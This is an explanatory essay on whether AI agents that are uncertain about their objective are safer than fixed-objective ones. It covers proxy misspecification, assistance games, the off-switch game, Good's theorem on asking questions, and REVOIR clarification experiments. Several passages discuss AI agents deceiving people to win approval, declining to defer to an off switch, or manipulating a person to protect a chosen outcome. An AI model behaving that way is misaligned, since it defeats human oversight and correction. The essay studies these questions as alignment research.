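# Is an AI that is uncertain about its objective safer than one with a fixed objective?

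## Fixed objectives, uncertain objectives and the claim that the second are safer

In artificial intelligence, an objective is a rule that gives every outcome a number, and an agent is anything that perceives its surroundings and acts on them. In most AI research, the designers write an objective, the agent treats it as certainly correct, and researchers consider the agent intelligent to the extent that it achieves outcomes with high numbers.

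The objective may be called a reward function, a utility function or, when low is good, a cost function. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, points out in *If We Succeed* (2022) that fixed objectives are also used outside AI, by control theorists who minimize costs and economists who maximize utility or welfare. He calls this approach the standard model and thinks it is the wrong foundation for powerful machines. He would have machines pursue what people want while remaining unsure what that is, and he argues that this makes them "more robust, controllable, and deferential". The question is whether he is right, especially when the designers of the uncertain machine have made mistakes too.

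A fixed-objective agent is the standard kind of agent. A reward-uncertain agent tries to do what people want and holds a probability distribution over what that might be.

### Why a fixed objective goes wrong

King Midas wished that everything he touched would turn to gold, and he starved because his food turned to gold too. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, treat the wish as an incomplete statement of what he wanted. The wish was a proxy objective, the term for the objective that an AI's designers write down, which may differ from the one they have in mind. Walsh and Osborne (2026), in *AI's 'King Midas' problem*, apply the king's name to careless prompts given to advanced AI.

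Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show why an agent usually won't leave alone the things its objective omits. In their model, a person cares about several attributes of the world. More of each is better, but resources are limited, so the agent cannot keep raising all of them. The agent optimizes a proxy that includes only some of these attributes. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that if the optimization converges, every omitted attribute ends up at its lowest possible value. If an omitted attribute were still above its minimum, the agent could lower it slightly and spend the freed resources on an attribute in the proxy. This would raise the proxy score, so the optimization could not yet have converged.

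Their example is a system that recommends content. The designer cares about ad revenue, engagement quality, diversity of content and community well-being. True utility is the sum of the four, but the proxy includes only revenue and engagement quality. No attribute can fall below zero, and limited resources mean that the squares of the four can add up to at most 100. Suppose revenue and engagement quality start at 1 each, and diversity and well-being at 7 each, for a total of 16. As the agent raises the first two evenly and lets the others fall, true utility climbs to 20, when all four equal 5, and anyone who checked the system then would have called it a success. True utility then drops to about 14, with diversity and well-being at zero, even though the proxy score rises the whole way.

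A fall from 16 to 14 is not a catastrophe, and Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell grant that driving an omitted attribute to its minimum need not be harmful. Their second theorem gives the condition for something worse. Suppose that, for every level of utility, the set of feasible states at least that good for the person is closed and bounded. Then optimizing any incomplete proxy eventually pushes true utility below any given level, provided that an omitted attribute can fall far enough. The size of the disaster therefore depends on how much utility can be lost through the omitted attributes.

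Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also study a remedy in which the person replaces the proxy at regular intervals as the state of the world changes. In theory, this leaves the person better off, even under adversarial assumptions about how the agent behaves. The machine is never uncertain about its objective, but because the person regularly replaces that objective with another fixed one, the result that makes unchanging proxies look so dangerous no longer holds.

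In *If We Succeed*, Russell treats fixed objectives as a special case, suitable when people can completely and correctly state the objectives relevant to what the machine can do. He returned to this in an October 2026 interview, the subject of The Information's *Aligning AI With Human Goals Might Be Impossible*. According to a Ukrainian account of the interview, InternetUA's *Повністю узгодити ШІ з людськими інтересами неможливо* (2026), he said that a robot that can only roll around a laboratory can safely follow an order to go to the lift, because a person can foresee most of what might follow. Problems arise when the machine can do much more. He also called perfect alignment, meaning machines that know exactly what people want, unattainable.

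### Three principles and a game

In *Human Compatible* (2019), Russell set out his alternative as three principles, which the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah quotes in a summary of the book. The machine's only objective is to realize human preferences as fully as possible. It is initially uncertain what those preferences are. The ultimate source of information about them is human behaviour. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) restates all three almost unchanged.

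Russell uses "behaviour" broadly, to include choices, commands, requests, permissions, inaction, and even the artifacts and social structures that people have built.

*Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) proposes a robot that helps people get what they want without copying their desires. In the paper's example, a robot that watches people in the morning can learn that they want coffee. It should then want the person to have coffee, rather than want coffee for itself. The paper acknowledges that the robot has a fixed objective in this sense, the person's reward, but the robot does not know what that reward depends on.

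Their paper formalizes this as a game between a person and a machine, now usually called an assistance game. A parameter θ, which the person knows and the machine does not, represents what the person wants. At each step the world is in some state s, the two players choose actions, written together as a, and both receive the same reward, R(s, a, θ). The machine observes the state and the person's actions, and uses them to choose its own. Because the players share the reward, both gain when the person teaches and the machine learns, though the rules require neither.

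A recent version, from Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026), in *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games*, repeats the game over many rounds and allows θ to change between them. In each round the assistant sees only the person's action before it picks its own. (Afterwards it does see the reward, which is more than many real assistants get.)

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues describe an office task in which a person needs paperclips and staples. A paperclip is worth θ and a staple is worth 1 − θ, where θ is between 0 and 1. The person makes two items by hand while the machine watches. Then the machine makes 90 paperclips, 90 staples, or 50 of each.

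The machine's hypothesis space is the set of objectives to which it assigns any probability, here the values of θ from 0 to 1. Its prior is how it distributes probability over that set before any evidence, and in this example every value is equally likely. The person then makes two paperclips. To learn from this, the machine needs a human model, an assumption about how people's behaviour depends on what they want. The simplest assumption is that people make whichever item they value more. θ must then be above one half, so the machine's posterior, its probabilities after the evidence, is spread evenly over the upper half of the range, and the average value of θ is 0.75. A batch of 90 paperclips now has an expected value of 67.5, while a mixed batch is worth 50 whatever θ is, so the machine makes paperclips.

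The objective, the prior, the hypothesis space and the human model may each be wrong, and any such error is called misspecification. The hypothesis space is misspecified if, for example, the person's drawer is already full and they want neither item, because no value of θ describes that preference. The human model is perhaps the most fragile part. In Russell's chess example, a machine that assumed both players were perfectly rational would see one of them lose and conclude that the loser had wanted to lose.

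### What people expect of the uncertain agent

Russell and others predict four kinds of behaviour from a reward-uncertain agent that a fixed-objective agent usually has no reason to show.

- It asks. The answer to a question may change which action is best, so it can be worth the delay. *AssistanceZero* (2025), a paper on training AI assistants through assistance games, argues that the set-up rewards an assistant for interacting with the user to resolve its uncertainty.
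- It accepts correction. A person who reaches for the off switch probably knows something that the machine does not, which is the idea behind *The Off-Switch Game* (2016), by Russell and three co-authors.
- It avoids what it cannot undo. More broadly, it tends to leave alone those parts of the world whose value to people it does not know.
- It treats ordinary human behaviour as evidence, including behaviour that nobody meant as instruction.

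*AssistanceZero* also claims that the assistant gains nothing by deceiving a person into approving, because its score depends on the true hidden reward and not on the person's feedback.

In discussing the off switch, Shah notes that a more uncertain machine generally defers more, but that a very uncertain one is also much less able to help. *The Off-Switch Game* therefore recommends "an appropriate level of uncertainty", which leaves open how designers would find that level.

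### Three meanings of "better even when imperfect"

Much of the theory describes a machine that plays the game optimally with a correct prior. Real machines will fall short of that, and not only because their priors are wrong. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues prove that, unless a widely doubted equality in complexity theory holds, no efficient learning method can guarantee more than 1 − 1/e (about 63 per cent) of the best pair of strategies' reward in the long run. The claim that matters in practice is therefore that the uncertain agent is better even when it is imperfect, and people can mean three different things by this.

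"Never worse" means that the uncertain agent does at least as well as the fixed one in every case. Russell cites a result that sounds similar but doesn't establish this. Under certain assumptions about its prior, a robot that solves an assistance game has nonnegative value to humans. Value in these games is an average over what the person might want, so the result means only that having the robot is, on average, at least as good as having no robot. That might also be true of a robot with a fixed objective.

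"Better on average" is a weaker claim. The uncertain agent may do worse than the fixed one in some cases, as long as it does better overall across the people and situations it could plausibly meet, when both agents have the same design error.

If "safer" means "less bad when it fails", the claim is only about the cases that go wrong. Shah raises this possibility when he considers how hard it will be to get the agent's model of humans right. An uncertain agent lets people shut it down, so they could perhaps correct mistakes in its model as they come up. He finds this plausible, but it is not obvious to him that it would be enough.

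Testing any of the three requires comparing two agents with the same information and the same design error, only one of which is uncertain about its objective. It is easy to compare unmatched agents by mistake. Suppose the designers of the office machine had fixed θ at 0.9. It would make 90 paperclips for everybody, and people who love staples would get almost no benefit. A reward-uncertain machine with an even prior would easily do better, but a good part of its advantage would come from its better starting guess.

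A fairer comparison is with a fixed-objective machine that takes the average of the same even prior, θ = 0.5, as certain truth. It ignores what the person does and makes 50 of each item, which are worth 50 in total, whatever θ is. The uncertain machine watches the person and then makes 90 of whatever the person made. Leaving aside the person's own two items, its output is worth 67.5 on average, so it does clearly better by that measure. But it still isn't "never worse". If θ is really 0.52, its 90 paperclips are worth 46.8, a little less than the mixed batch, even though nobody has made a design error.

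Suppose that people sometimes slip and make the item they value less, but the designers' model of people assumes they never do. If someone with θ = 0.9 makes two staples by mistake, the uncertain machine makes 90 more, worth only 9 in total, while the fixed machine's output is worth its usual 50. Averaged over everyone, though, the uncertain machine still does better until people slip about 39 per cent of the time.

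The design of the office task favors the fixed machine in some ways. There is no off switch, the machine cannot ask a question, and the fixed machine happens to choose a safe middle option. The fixed machine also never uses its model of the human, so errors in that model cannot hurt its results. Changing any of these features may well change the numbers, which is a reason to examine each claimed benefit separately.

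Even if the uncertain agent clearly did better than the fixed one, two objections would remain. Its safety might come from plain caution, such as a built-in preference for inaction or for small effects, with beliefs about human preferences adding little. Uncertainty may also only rename the problem of specifying the objective, since designers must now specify a prior, a hypothesis space and a human model.

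## When uncertainty about the objective changes nothing

In the office task, the reward-uncertain machine did better than the fixed one because it saw the person make two items before it chose a batch. If it had to choose without watching anyone, 90 of either item would have an expected value of 45 under its even prior, compared with 50 for the mixed batch. It would therefore make the mixed batch, just as the fixed machine does, despite being uncertain about what the person wants.

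More generally, an agent that maximizes expected reward and can learn nothing more about that reward acts exactly as if it were certain of the mean objective. This is the average of all the candidate objectives, weighted by their probabilities. *The Off-Switch Game*, by Russell and three co-authors, describes this result as well known in its introduction.

### Why the average is enough

The proof is shortest when the reward is linear in θ. Let φ(s, a) be a list of features that result from taking action a in state s, such as the number of paperclips and the number of staples. Let θ be a list of weights, one for each feature, so that the reward is the weighted sum θ · φ(s, a). The agent doesn't know θ, so it scores each action by its expected reward:

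E[θ · φ(s, a)] = E[θ] · φ(s, a)

The features don't depend on θ, so the expectation applies to θ alone. An agent certain that the weights were E[θ] would compute the same right-hand side. The two agents therefore give every action the same score and choose the same action.

When the agent acts over many steps, the argument also requires θ to be statistically independent of Φ, the total of each feature that the agent collects over its whole run. Then E[θ · Φ] = E[θ] · E[Φ]. θ and Φ are independent if θ affects neither what happens in the world nor what the agent sees. An agent that sees its own rewards would violate this condition, because rewards depend on θ.

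The office task shows what happens when the condition fails. The machine that watches the person makes 90 paperclips half the time and 90 staples half the time, an average of 45 of each. If its choice of batch had nothing to do with θ, that output would be worth 45. It is worth 67.5 because the machine tends to make paperclips for people who want paperclips. The extra 22.5 comes entirely from the correlation between what the person wants and what the machine makes, and the machine can only achieve that correlation by using evidence.

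In *Should Robots be Obedient?*, Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2017) apply the one-step argument to a setting where the robot does receive evidence. In each round, a person gives the robot an order and the robot decides whether to follow it. The rounds are independent, so the robot's current action doesn't affect its later choices. They prove that the optimal robot always picks the best action for its posterior mean, the average of θ given all the orders so far. Within a single round, it acts just like a fixed-objective agent whose θ equals that mean. Over several rounds the two may act differently, because each new order can shift the uncertain robot's mean while the fixed agent's θ does not change.

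If the reward isn't linear in θ, the agent must average the rewards, not the parameter. Suppose a thermostat's designers think a person's ideal temperature is equally likely to be 18 or 24 degrees, and that the person is comfortable only within one degree of it. The average ideal is 21 degrees, which would be uncomfortable in either case. The mean objective gives 18 and 24 a score of one half each and 21 a score of zero, so a thermostat that maximized it would pick 18 or 24. A reward-uncertain thermostat that could learn nothing more would do the same.

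*On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) treats the general case, with no assumption that the reward is linear. Let V(π, R) be the value of following plan π when the true reward function is R. Without further evidence, the agent has to choose one plan for all the candidates, and the best it can do is the left-hand side of this inequality:

max over π of E[V(π, R)] ≤ E[max over π of V(π, R)]

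The left-hand side is also the value of the best plan for the mean objective. The right-hand side is the value the agent could expect if it learned R before choosing its plan. It can't be smaller than the left-hand side, because for each R the best plan for that R does at least as well as any other. The gap between the two sides is the value of reward information. It is zero when a single plan is best for every candidate, so uncertainty also changes nothing in that case, even if the agent doesn't know which candidate describes what people want.

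### Buying durian ice cream

Russell and Norvig's textbook *Artificial Intelligence* illustrates the equivalence in the fourth edition's section on unknown preferences. A buyer in an ice-cream shop can choose durian, a flavour they have never tried. People disagree strongly about durian. Russell's *Human Compatible* cites one opinion that it surpasses every other fruit and another that likens it to sewage and used surgical swabs.

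Some invented numbers make the choice concrete. The shop has vanilla and durian, and both cost $3. The buyer values vanilla at $5. There is a 40 per cent chance that they will love durian, which would make it worth $30 to them, and a 60 per cent chance that they will hate it so much that they would pay $10 to avoid eating it. After subtracting the price, the gains and losses are:

| Choice | Buyer loves durian (40%) | Buyer hates durian (60%) |
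|---|---|---|
| Durian | +$27 | −$13 |
| Vanilla | +$2 | +$2 |

If the shop doesn't offer tastes, durian has an expected gain of 0.4 × 27 − 0.6 × 13 = $3, against $2 for vanilla. The buyer chooses durian, as would someone who knew it was worth $6 to them. The buyer will probably hate it, and someone who considered only the most likely outcome would choose vanilla, but the expected gain also depends on the size of each possible gain or loss.

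The buyer makes the same choice when the stakes are higher. If loving durian is worth $300 and hating it costs $190, the average value is still $6, so the expected gain is still $3. The buyer still chooses durian, despite a 60 per cent chance of hating it. Being unsure doesn't make an expected-value maximizer cautious. A reward-uncertain AI in the same position would take an action that might be terrible for people whenever that action had the highest average value.

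Uncertainty can still help by producing a better average objective. The proxy in Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's recommender system left out diversity and community well-being. Suppose an agent thinks this proxy and the full list of four attributes are equally likely to be what people want. Its mean objective then gives diversity and well-being half the weight of the other two attributes. Under the same resource limit, it would set revenue and engagement quality at about 6.3 each, and diversity and well-being at about 3.2 each. True utility would be about 19, compared with about 14 under the proxy and a maximum of 20.

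That is a large improvement, but an agent certain of those half weights would do exactly as well. The improvement comes from including the omitted attributes, which designers could also have done with a fixed objective. A fair test therefore compares the uncertain agent with one that is certain of the mean objective, like the fixed machine in the office task.

### Treating what people want as a hidden fact

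If the shop does offer tastes, the buyer can no longer replace the uncertain value of durian with its average. A taste might change the uncertain buyer's mind, but it would be no use to a buyer who was certain that durian was worth $6. However, another way of describing the uncertain buyer as an ordinary decision-maker works whether or not the shop offers tastes.

We can treat "this buyer loves durian" as a fact about the world that the buyer hasn't yet discovered. The table above then gives a single, known objective. It lists one number for every choice and every state of the world. The buyer knows all the numbers but not which column applies.

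This makes the problem much like deciding whether to carry an umbrella. In Russell and Song's lecture slides, *Decision Networks and VPI*, leaving the umbrella at home is worth 100 in sun and 0 in rain, while taking it is worth 20 in sun and 70 in rain. If the chance of sun is 70 per cent, leaving it has an expected value of 70 and taking it 35. Checking the forecast first raises the expected value to 76.4, because taking the umbrella is better when the forecast is bad. This person is unsure about the weather, not their objective, and the durian buyer's problem has the same structure.

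Milli and colleagues model their robot's problem as a partially observable Markov decision process, a standard model of an agent that has to act without seeing everything that matters. The state has two parts, the state of the world s and the person's reward parameters θ. The robot sees s and the person's order, but never sees θ directly. It maximizes one known function, R(s, a, θ), where a is the robot's action.

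A sceptic would therefore be right that a reward-uncertain agent still has a fixed objective. The agent follows the usual decision rule of maximizing the expected value of a known function. This requires no new kind of rationality, and a designer can in principle use existing methods for planning under partial observability.

A reward-uncertain agent can be described as having a known reward function, but it need not behave like a fixed-objective agent in the sense that matters for safety. The fixed-objective agent is certain of R(s, a), which doesn't depend on θ, so it has no reason to care what people's behaviour might reveal about θ. The reward-uncertain agent's function depends on θ, which it doesn't know but can learn about from information about people. Replacing the candidate reward functions with their mean removes θ, which is harmless only when the agent has no prospect of learning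 about θ. Moving θ into the hidden state keeps it in the function, so that description remains accurate when the agent can learn.

### When uncertainty does change behaviour

Uncertainty about the objective can affect the behaviour of an agent that maximizes expected reward only if the agent can still receive evidence about that objective and expects that some possible evidence would change what it does.

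Suppose the ice-cream shop offers a free taste, so the buyer can find out whether they love durian before choosing. They then get durian if they do and vanilla if they don't, for an expected gain of 0.4 × 27 + 0.6 × 2 = $12, up from $3. In the high-stakes version, the expected gain with a taste is $120. The wider spread of possible values didn't change the choice when the buyer couldn't taste first, but it makes the taste far more valuable.

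Some evidence would be useless to the same buyer. With the original numbers, durian is the better choice as long as the chance of loving it is above 37.5 per cent. Suppose a cousin's opinion could raise that chance to 45 per cent or lower it to 38 per cent. The buyer would learn something from either opinion but would still buy durian, so they have no reason to phone the cousin.

An uncertain robot also gains nothing by waiting for a person whose decision is unrelated to the action's value. Russell and Song describe a robot considering an action whose value to a person could be anything from −40 to +60, with every value equally likely. Acting at once is worth +10 on average, and switching itself off is worth 0. If the person knows the action's value and blocks the action when that value is negative, waiting for the person's decision is worth +18 on average. If the person decides by tossing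 a coin, waiting is worth only +5 on average, so the robot should act at once, although it is just as uncertain as before.

*The Off-Switch Game* shows more generally that an AI gains nothing by waiting for a person's choice if that choice is unrelated to the value of the action. The expected value of waiting is then a weighted average of the values of acting and switching off, so it can't exceed the larger of the two.

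The robot decides whether to wait based on its own model of the person. If it wrongly believes that people press off switches at random, it will have no reason to wait, however well informed they are. Evidence that an agent didn't plan for can still change what it does afterwards, as each order may do for Milli and colleagues' robot. But an agent will ask a question, or hold back from an action that would rule out other choices, only if it expects the resulting evidence to be useful. Neth (2025), in *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed*, argues that designers can't assume an agent will expect this, because an AI agent might not value learning, and even one that does might not be certain that it will learn what people actually prefer.

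The condition also has to keep holding, since an agent that has finished learning is again equivalent to one with a fixed objective. Designers can escape the equivalence by changing the decision rule. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) does this by giving a robot a posterior over rewards and having it plan risk-aversely, but the robot then no longer simply maximizes expected reward.

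In *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control*, Russell calls uncertainty about objectives a relatively unstudied concept in AI. This may be partly because the uncertainty makes no difference in problems where the agent can't learn about its reward, so researchers who study those problems can leave it out. *The Off-Switch Game*, which Russell co-wrote, argues that an agent with an off switch can learn about its reward, because a person who reaches for the switch reveals something about what they want.

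That reply seems right, but it narrows the claim. If a designer gives a machine a probability distribution over human preferences but no model connecting those preferences to anything the machine can observe, the machine is in effect a fixed-objective agent. Any safety benefit an expected-reward maximizer gets from uncertainty depends on having such a model.

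## Why an uncertain agent asks before it acts

In the ice-cream shop, a free taste raised the buyer's expected gain, and the cousin's opinion would have left it unchanged. In 1967 the statistician I. J. Good proved that an agent that maximizes expected utility and meets a few other conditions never expects to do worse by making a free observation before choosing. A person's answer is an observation, so the theorem gives an agent that is uncertain about its reward a reason to ask people what they want.

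### Good's theorem

One answer usually reveals only part of what a person wants, but Good's theorem also covers partial answers. *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence* (Torsell, 2024) sets out the proof step by step.

Let θ be what the person wants, P(θ) the agent's prior, U(a, θ) the value of action a given θ, and e one of the possible answers. The agent's two options are worth:

Acting now: max over a of Σ_θ P(θ) U(a, θ)

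Asking first: Σ_e P(e) × [max over a of Σ_θ P(θ | e) U(a, θ)]

Now let g(e, a) = Σ_θ P(θ) P(e | θ) U(a, θ). This is the part of action a's expected value that comes from the cases in which the person gives answer e, so adding g over all the answers gives the whole expected value of a. By Bayes' rule, P(e) P(θ | e) equals P(θ) P(e | θ), which means that the two options are also worth:

Acting now: max over a of Σ_e g(e, a)

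Asking first: Σ_e [max over a of g(e, a)]

Skyrms points out in *The Value of Knowledge* that the two formulas differ only in the order of the sum and the maximum. An agent that acts now has to choose one action without knowing the answer, while an agent that asks can choose the best action for each answer. The agent that asks could still choose the same action every time, so it can't expect to do worse, and it expects to do strictly better unless a single action is best after every answer.

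The proof relies on these assumptions:

- The agent maximizes expected utility. Agents that follow other decision rules, such as some that give extra weight to the worst case, may rationally refuse free information.
- Learning is free. It costs nothing, and it leaves the agent's options and their outcomes as they were. Skyrms illustrates a failure with an Abbott and Costello film, in which Costello has to keep a match dry and lights it to make sure. Neth adds that a machine's proposal might change what the person wants.
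- The agent is certain that it will update by Bayes' rule and then choose the best action. Skyrms imagines a prisoner who expects a worm in his brain to make him believe the opposite of whatever he observes. He has no reason to look.

*Learning the Value of Value Learning* (2025) lists a further condition, that the agent's choice does not affect how likely each state of the world is. It notes that this condition fails in some games between several agents, where more information can reduce expected utility. Assistance games are usually less prone to this problem, because both players share a reward and the person's wishes exist before the machine acts.

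Even when every assumption holds, the theorem concerns only what the agent expects. The Polish logician Janina Hosiasson published a related result in 1931. In Torsell's reconstruction, she argues that a bettor with more evidence does at least as well in actual winnings as one with less, but the argument requires the bettor's probabilities to match the real frequencies of events. A machine with a wrong prior has no such assurance, so it may be mistaken in expecting the answer to help.

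### When a question is worth its cost

Questions take up people's time, so they are rarely free. If a question costs c, an agent that maximizes expected utility should ask when

(value of asking first) − (value of acting now) > c

Suppose someone tells an assistant to book a restaurant table for "next Friday". Some people mean the coming Friday, and others mean the Friday after. The right booking is worth 10 to the person, the wrong one is worth 0, and having to answer a question subtracts 1.

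If the assistant thinks there is a 70 per cent chance that they mean the later Friday, booking that day at once has an expected value of 7. A reliable answer would guarantee the right booking, so asking is worth 10 − 1 = 9. The table below shows how these values change with the assistant's confidence, and how they change if the assistant knows that one answer in ten is wrong.

| Chance that the person means the later Friday | Book at once | Ask, if answers are always right | Ask, if one answer in ten is wrong |
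|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 5 | 9 | 8 |
| 70% | 7 | 9 | 8 |
| 85% | 8.5 | 9 | 8 |
| 95% | 9.5 | 9 | 8.5 |

With reliable answers, the expected improvement from asking is 10 times the chance of a wrong booking. Asking stops being worthwhile when the assistant is 90 per cent sure, or 80 per cent sure with the less reliable answers. With those less reliable answers, asking has no benefit at all above 90 per cent, because the assistant would make the same booking whatever it heard.

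Whether the assistant should ask depends as much on how bad a mistake would be as on how unsure it is. If a wrong booking left the person 1,000 worse off, the assistant should ask even when it was 99 per cent sure. If the person hardly minded, so that the wrong Friday was still worth 9.5, it should never ask, even when it was only 50 per cent sure.

The same rule determines when to stop asking. Suppose the assistant starts out 70 per cent sure that the person means the later Friday, and knows that one answer in ten is wrong. If the person says the later Friday, the assistant's confidence rises to about 95 per cent, and a second, equally reliable answer could not change the booking. *Information and Learning in Economic Theory* (2022) includes a similar exercise, in which a second independent observation has no value once the agent has the first. If the person instead says the coming Friday,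 the assistant is only about 79 per cent sure that this is what they mean. A second answer would then improve the booking by about 1.06 on average, just enough to make asking again worthwhile.

### What the fixed agent asks about

A matched fixed-objective assistant starts with the same information but is certain of the mean objective, which gives the later Friday a score of 7 and the coming Friday a score of 3. Good's theorem applies to this agent too, so it has a reason to ask about facts. It might phone the restaurant to check that it opens on Fridays, since the answer could change the booking. But it has no reason to ask the person which Friday they meant, because the later Friday would still score 7 and the coming one 3 whatever they replied. Asking would subtract 1 from the score without improving the booking.

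(It might ask if it expected the person to cancel a booking they disliked, because a cancellation would lower its score. It would then be trying to protect its booking, not to find the right one.)

The two assistants differ most when their designers have the odds wrong. Suppose that only 40 per cent of people really mean the later Friday, but both assistants start with an estimate of 70 per cent. The fixed one books the later Friday for everybody and averages 4. The uncertain one asks and, with reliable answers, averages 9. Its mistaken estimate does no harm because it leaves enough doubt to make asking worthwhile. If the designers had set the odds at 95 per cent, the uncertain assistant would not have asked either, and both would have averaged 4.

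Asking can also leave the uncertain assistant worse off than the fixed one. If 97 per cent of people mean the later Friday, the fixed assistant averages 9.7, while the uncertain one, which still assumes 70 per cent and so asks, averages 9. If the 70 per cent figure is correct but the uncertain assistant wrongly assumes that people always answer correctly, its advantage disappears when one answer in five is wrong. With a reliable person, the uncertain assistant can lose at most the 1 deducted for asking, while the fixed assistant can lose the booking's full value of 10.

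### Choosing the moment for a question

An assistant can do part of a job before asking a question, or wait to see whether it needs to ask at all. Rohin Shah and co-authors argue in *Benefits of Assistance over Reward Learning* (2020) that this favours designing an agent to learn its objective while it acts, rather than beforehand.

In the more common design, called reward learning, one part of the system works out what the person wants and another part acts on the result. In a design called assistance, a single policy (a rule for choosing what to do in each situation) does both and treats the person as part of its surroundings.

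In one set of examples, a robot has to bake a pie for someone who is at work and can't answer questions, and it doesn't know which filling she wants. An assistive robot makes the crust, which every pie needs, and asks about the filling when she gets home. It also doesn't know how she likes to dispose of spoiled food, but it asks only if some of the ingredients have gone bad, because otherwise the answer doesn't matter. If she helps with the pie, the robot may not need to ask about the filling, because it can watch which one she picks.

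A system with separate parts for learning and acting has trouble doing any of this. The learning part has no information about the task, so it can't determine that the disposal question will probably never matter. The acting part treats the learned reward as certain, which makes it a fixed-objective agent. Even if the system alternated between learning and acting, the acting part would finish the pie while the person was out, using the filling with the highest average score. It would have no reason to stop at the crust, because its plan wouldn't account for the answer it could get that evening.

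The assistive robot has no separate goal of learning. In *Extracting and Using Preference Information from the State of the World*, Shah likewise treats learning as useful to such a robot only as a means to an end.

### REVOIR

Exact planning for an assistance problem quickly becomes intractable, especially in conversation, where nobody can list everything a person might mean. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026) introduces an approximation called REVOIR, which uses an ordinary language model to apply the cost-of-asking rule.

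In question-answering tests of REVOIR, the language model first proposes five things the user might mean. It scores each from 0 to 10 for how well it fits the conversation, and REVOIR rescales the scores into probabilities. The model then drafts five possible questions. For each question, it predicts how a user with each of the five intentions would answer. After each predicted answer, it revises the probabilities, drafts a response to the original request and grades that response. The value of a question is the average grade minus a penalty for long messages. REVOIR asks the best question if its value is higher than that of responding at once.

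This procedure doesn't satisfy Good's last assumption, because REVOIR samples possible responses and may miss the best one. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues prove a weaker result for such a system, that asking beats acting at once if the expected gain from the answer is larger than the expected loss from imperfect sampling. REVOIR also looks only one question ahead, so it may undervalue a question that is useful only in combination with another.

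They tested it on CondAmbigQA, a set of 2,000 ambiguous queries such as who played Santa in *Miracle on 34th Street*, a film with several remakes. One language model played the user, and another graded the final answer from 0 to 1. The results below are for Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model, in the setting where the conversation ended with its first answer. ReAct is a common method in which a model alternates between written reasoning and actions, and decides for itself whether to ask the user a question.

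| Method | Questions per conversation | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Answer directly | 0 | 0.495 |
| Model fine-tuned to ask (the version that asks most) | 3.3 | 0.451 |
| Ask until uncertainty is low | 3.9 | 0.522 |
| ReAct | 3.8 | 0.541 |
| REIGN, at its best | 5.3 | 0.540 |
| REVOIR, medium-low word budget | 3.1 | 0.540 |
| REVOIR, at its best | 5.6 | 0.553 |
| ReAct, best of 20 samples | 5.6 | 0.564 |
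| ReAct, given the correct answer | 0 | 0.619 |

The most informative comparison is with REIGN, a variant of REVOIR that has the same beliefs and prompts but rates a question by how much the answer would reduce its uncertainty, rather than by how much it would improve the response. REVOIR matched REIGN's best score with about two fewer questions. With larger word budgets, REIGN asked more questions, about nine per conversation, but its score did not improve.

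The differences in score are small, though. Answering directly scored 0.495, and knowing the correct answer raised this only to 0.619. REVOIR at its best closed a little under half of that gap. ReAct did slightly better than REVOIR when it drew 20 samples and chose among them, but this took more than three times as many tokens (the units of text that a model reads and writes).

REVOIR's lead was larger on ADAPT, a simulated household where an agent prepares meals for a user with hidden preferences, such as non-dairy milk. REVOIR used Llama-3.1-70B and examples of other users' preferences. It satisfied 59 per cent of preferences for users like those in the examples and 56 per cent for new users. A model fine-tuned to ask questions satisfied 44 per cent and asked about five times as many questions as REVOIR. Some of REVOIR's lead came from the examples. Without them, it satisfied 50 to 52 per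 cent, about the same as an agent that always asked, but it asked one-eleventh as many questions.

Nguyen-Hien and colleagues also tested REVOIR with a wrong model of the user. In one in five replies, the simulated user brushed off a question with a remark such as "Just go with your best guess." REVOIR's user model did not account for these replies, but REVOIR still scored highest when the first answer ended the conversation. This is encouraging for the claim that uncertain agents cope with design errors, but the test was mild because a brush-off only withholds information and does not mislead the agent as a confident wrong answer would.

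Nearly all of this evidence comes from simulated users. In a small check, people agreed with the simulated user about whether an answer was satisfactory in 72 of 89 cases. When people preferred one of two answers, the automatic grader agreed with them in 41 of 57 cases.

### How often language models ask

The same experiments measured how often models asked questions when they had to decide for themselves whether to ask. OpenAI's GPT-5.4-mini, using ReAct, asked very few once its reasoning effort was set above "low". More reasoning brought only limited and uneven gains in score. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues suggest that the model used the extra reasoning to improve its answer rather than to decide whether to ask. Every query in the set was ambiguous, so the drop in questions probably doesn't reflect less real uncertainty about what the user meant.

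Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 also asked very few questions. Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite often covered several interpretations at once, so it didn't need to ask. When asked about Santa, it named actors from five versions of the story. With more than minimal reasoning, its direct answers outscored every method that asked questions. It helped that the grading did not penalize length, but the strategy is reasonable. It resembles the mixed batch of paperclips and staples, which is acceptable whatever the person wants. Under the rule, the agent should ask fewer questions when such an option loses little value.

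These models are all small, and larger ones may behave differently. But the results show that asking fewer questions is not always a mistake, and that the number of questions a model asks is a poor measure of how well it handles uncertainty.

A better test would change the value of asking a question and check whether the model adjusts. In a second version of the task, the user could correct a wrong answer, which should often make asking less worthwhile. In the restaurant example, suppose the person can fix a wrong booking, but doing so lowers the value by 2. Booking the later Friday at once is then worth 10 − 0.3 × 2 = 9.4, compared with 9 for asking, so the assistant should book without asking.

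REVOIR adjusted in this way. With its largest word budget, its questions fell from 5.6 to 2.6 per conversation, and the total was only 3.9 even including the user's corrections. With its smallest budget, the total rose slightly. Llama-3.1-8B using ReAct asked more questions, up from 3.8 to 4.5, not counting corrections. Claude Haiku 4.5 almost stopped asking, as the rule would often recommend, but it had asked very little before.

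### Could a fixed objective produce the same questions?

A sceptic could agree that an agent should ask questions but see no need for it to be uncertain about its objective. Designers could give a fixed-objective agent a bonus for each question, or train a model on dialogues in which assistants ask good questions.

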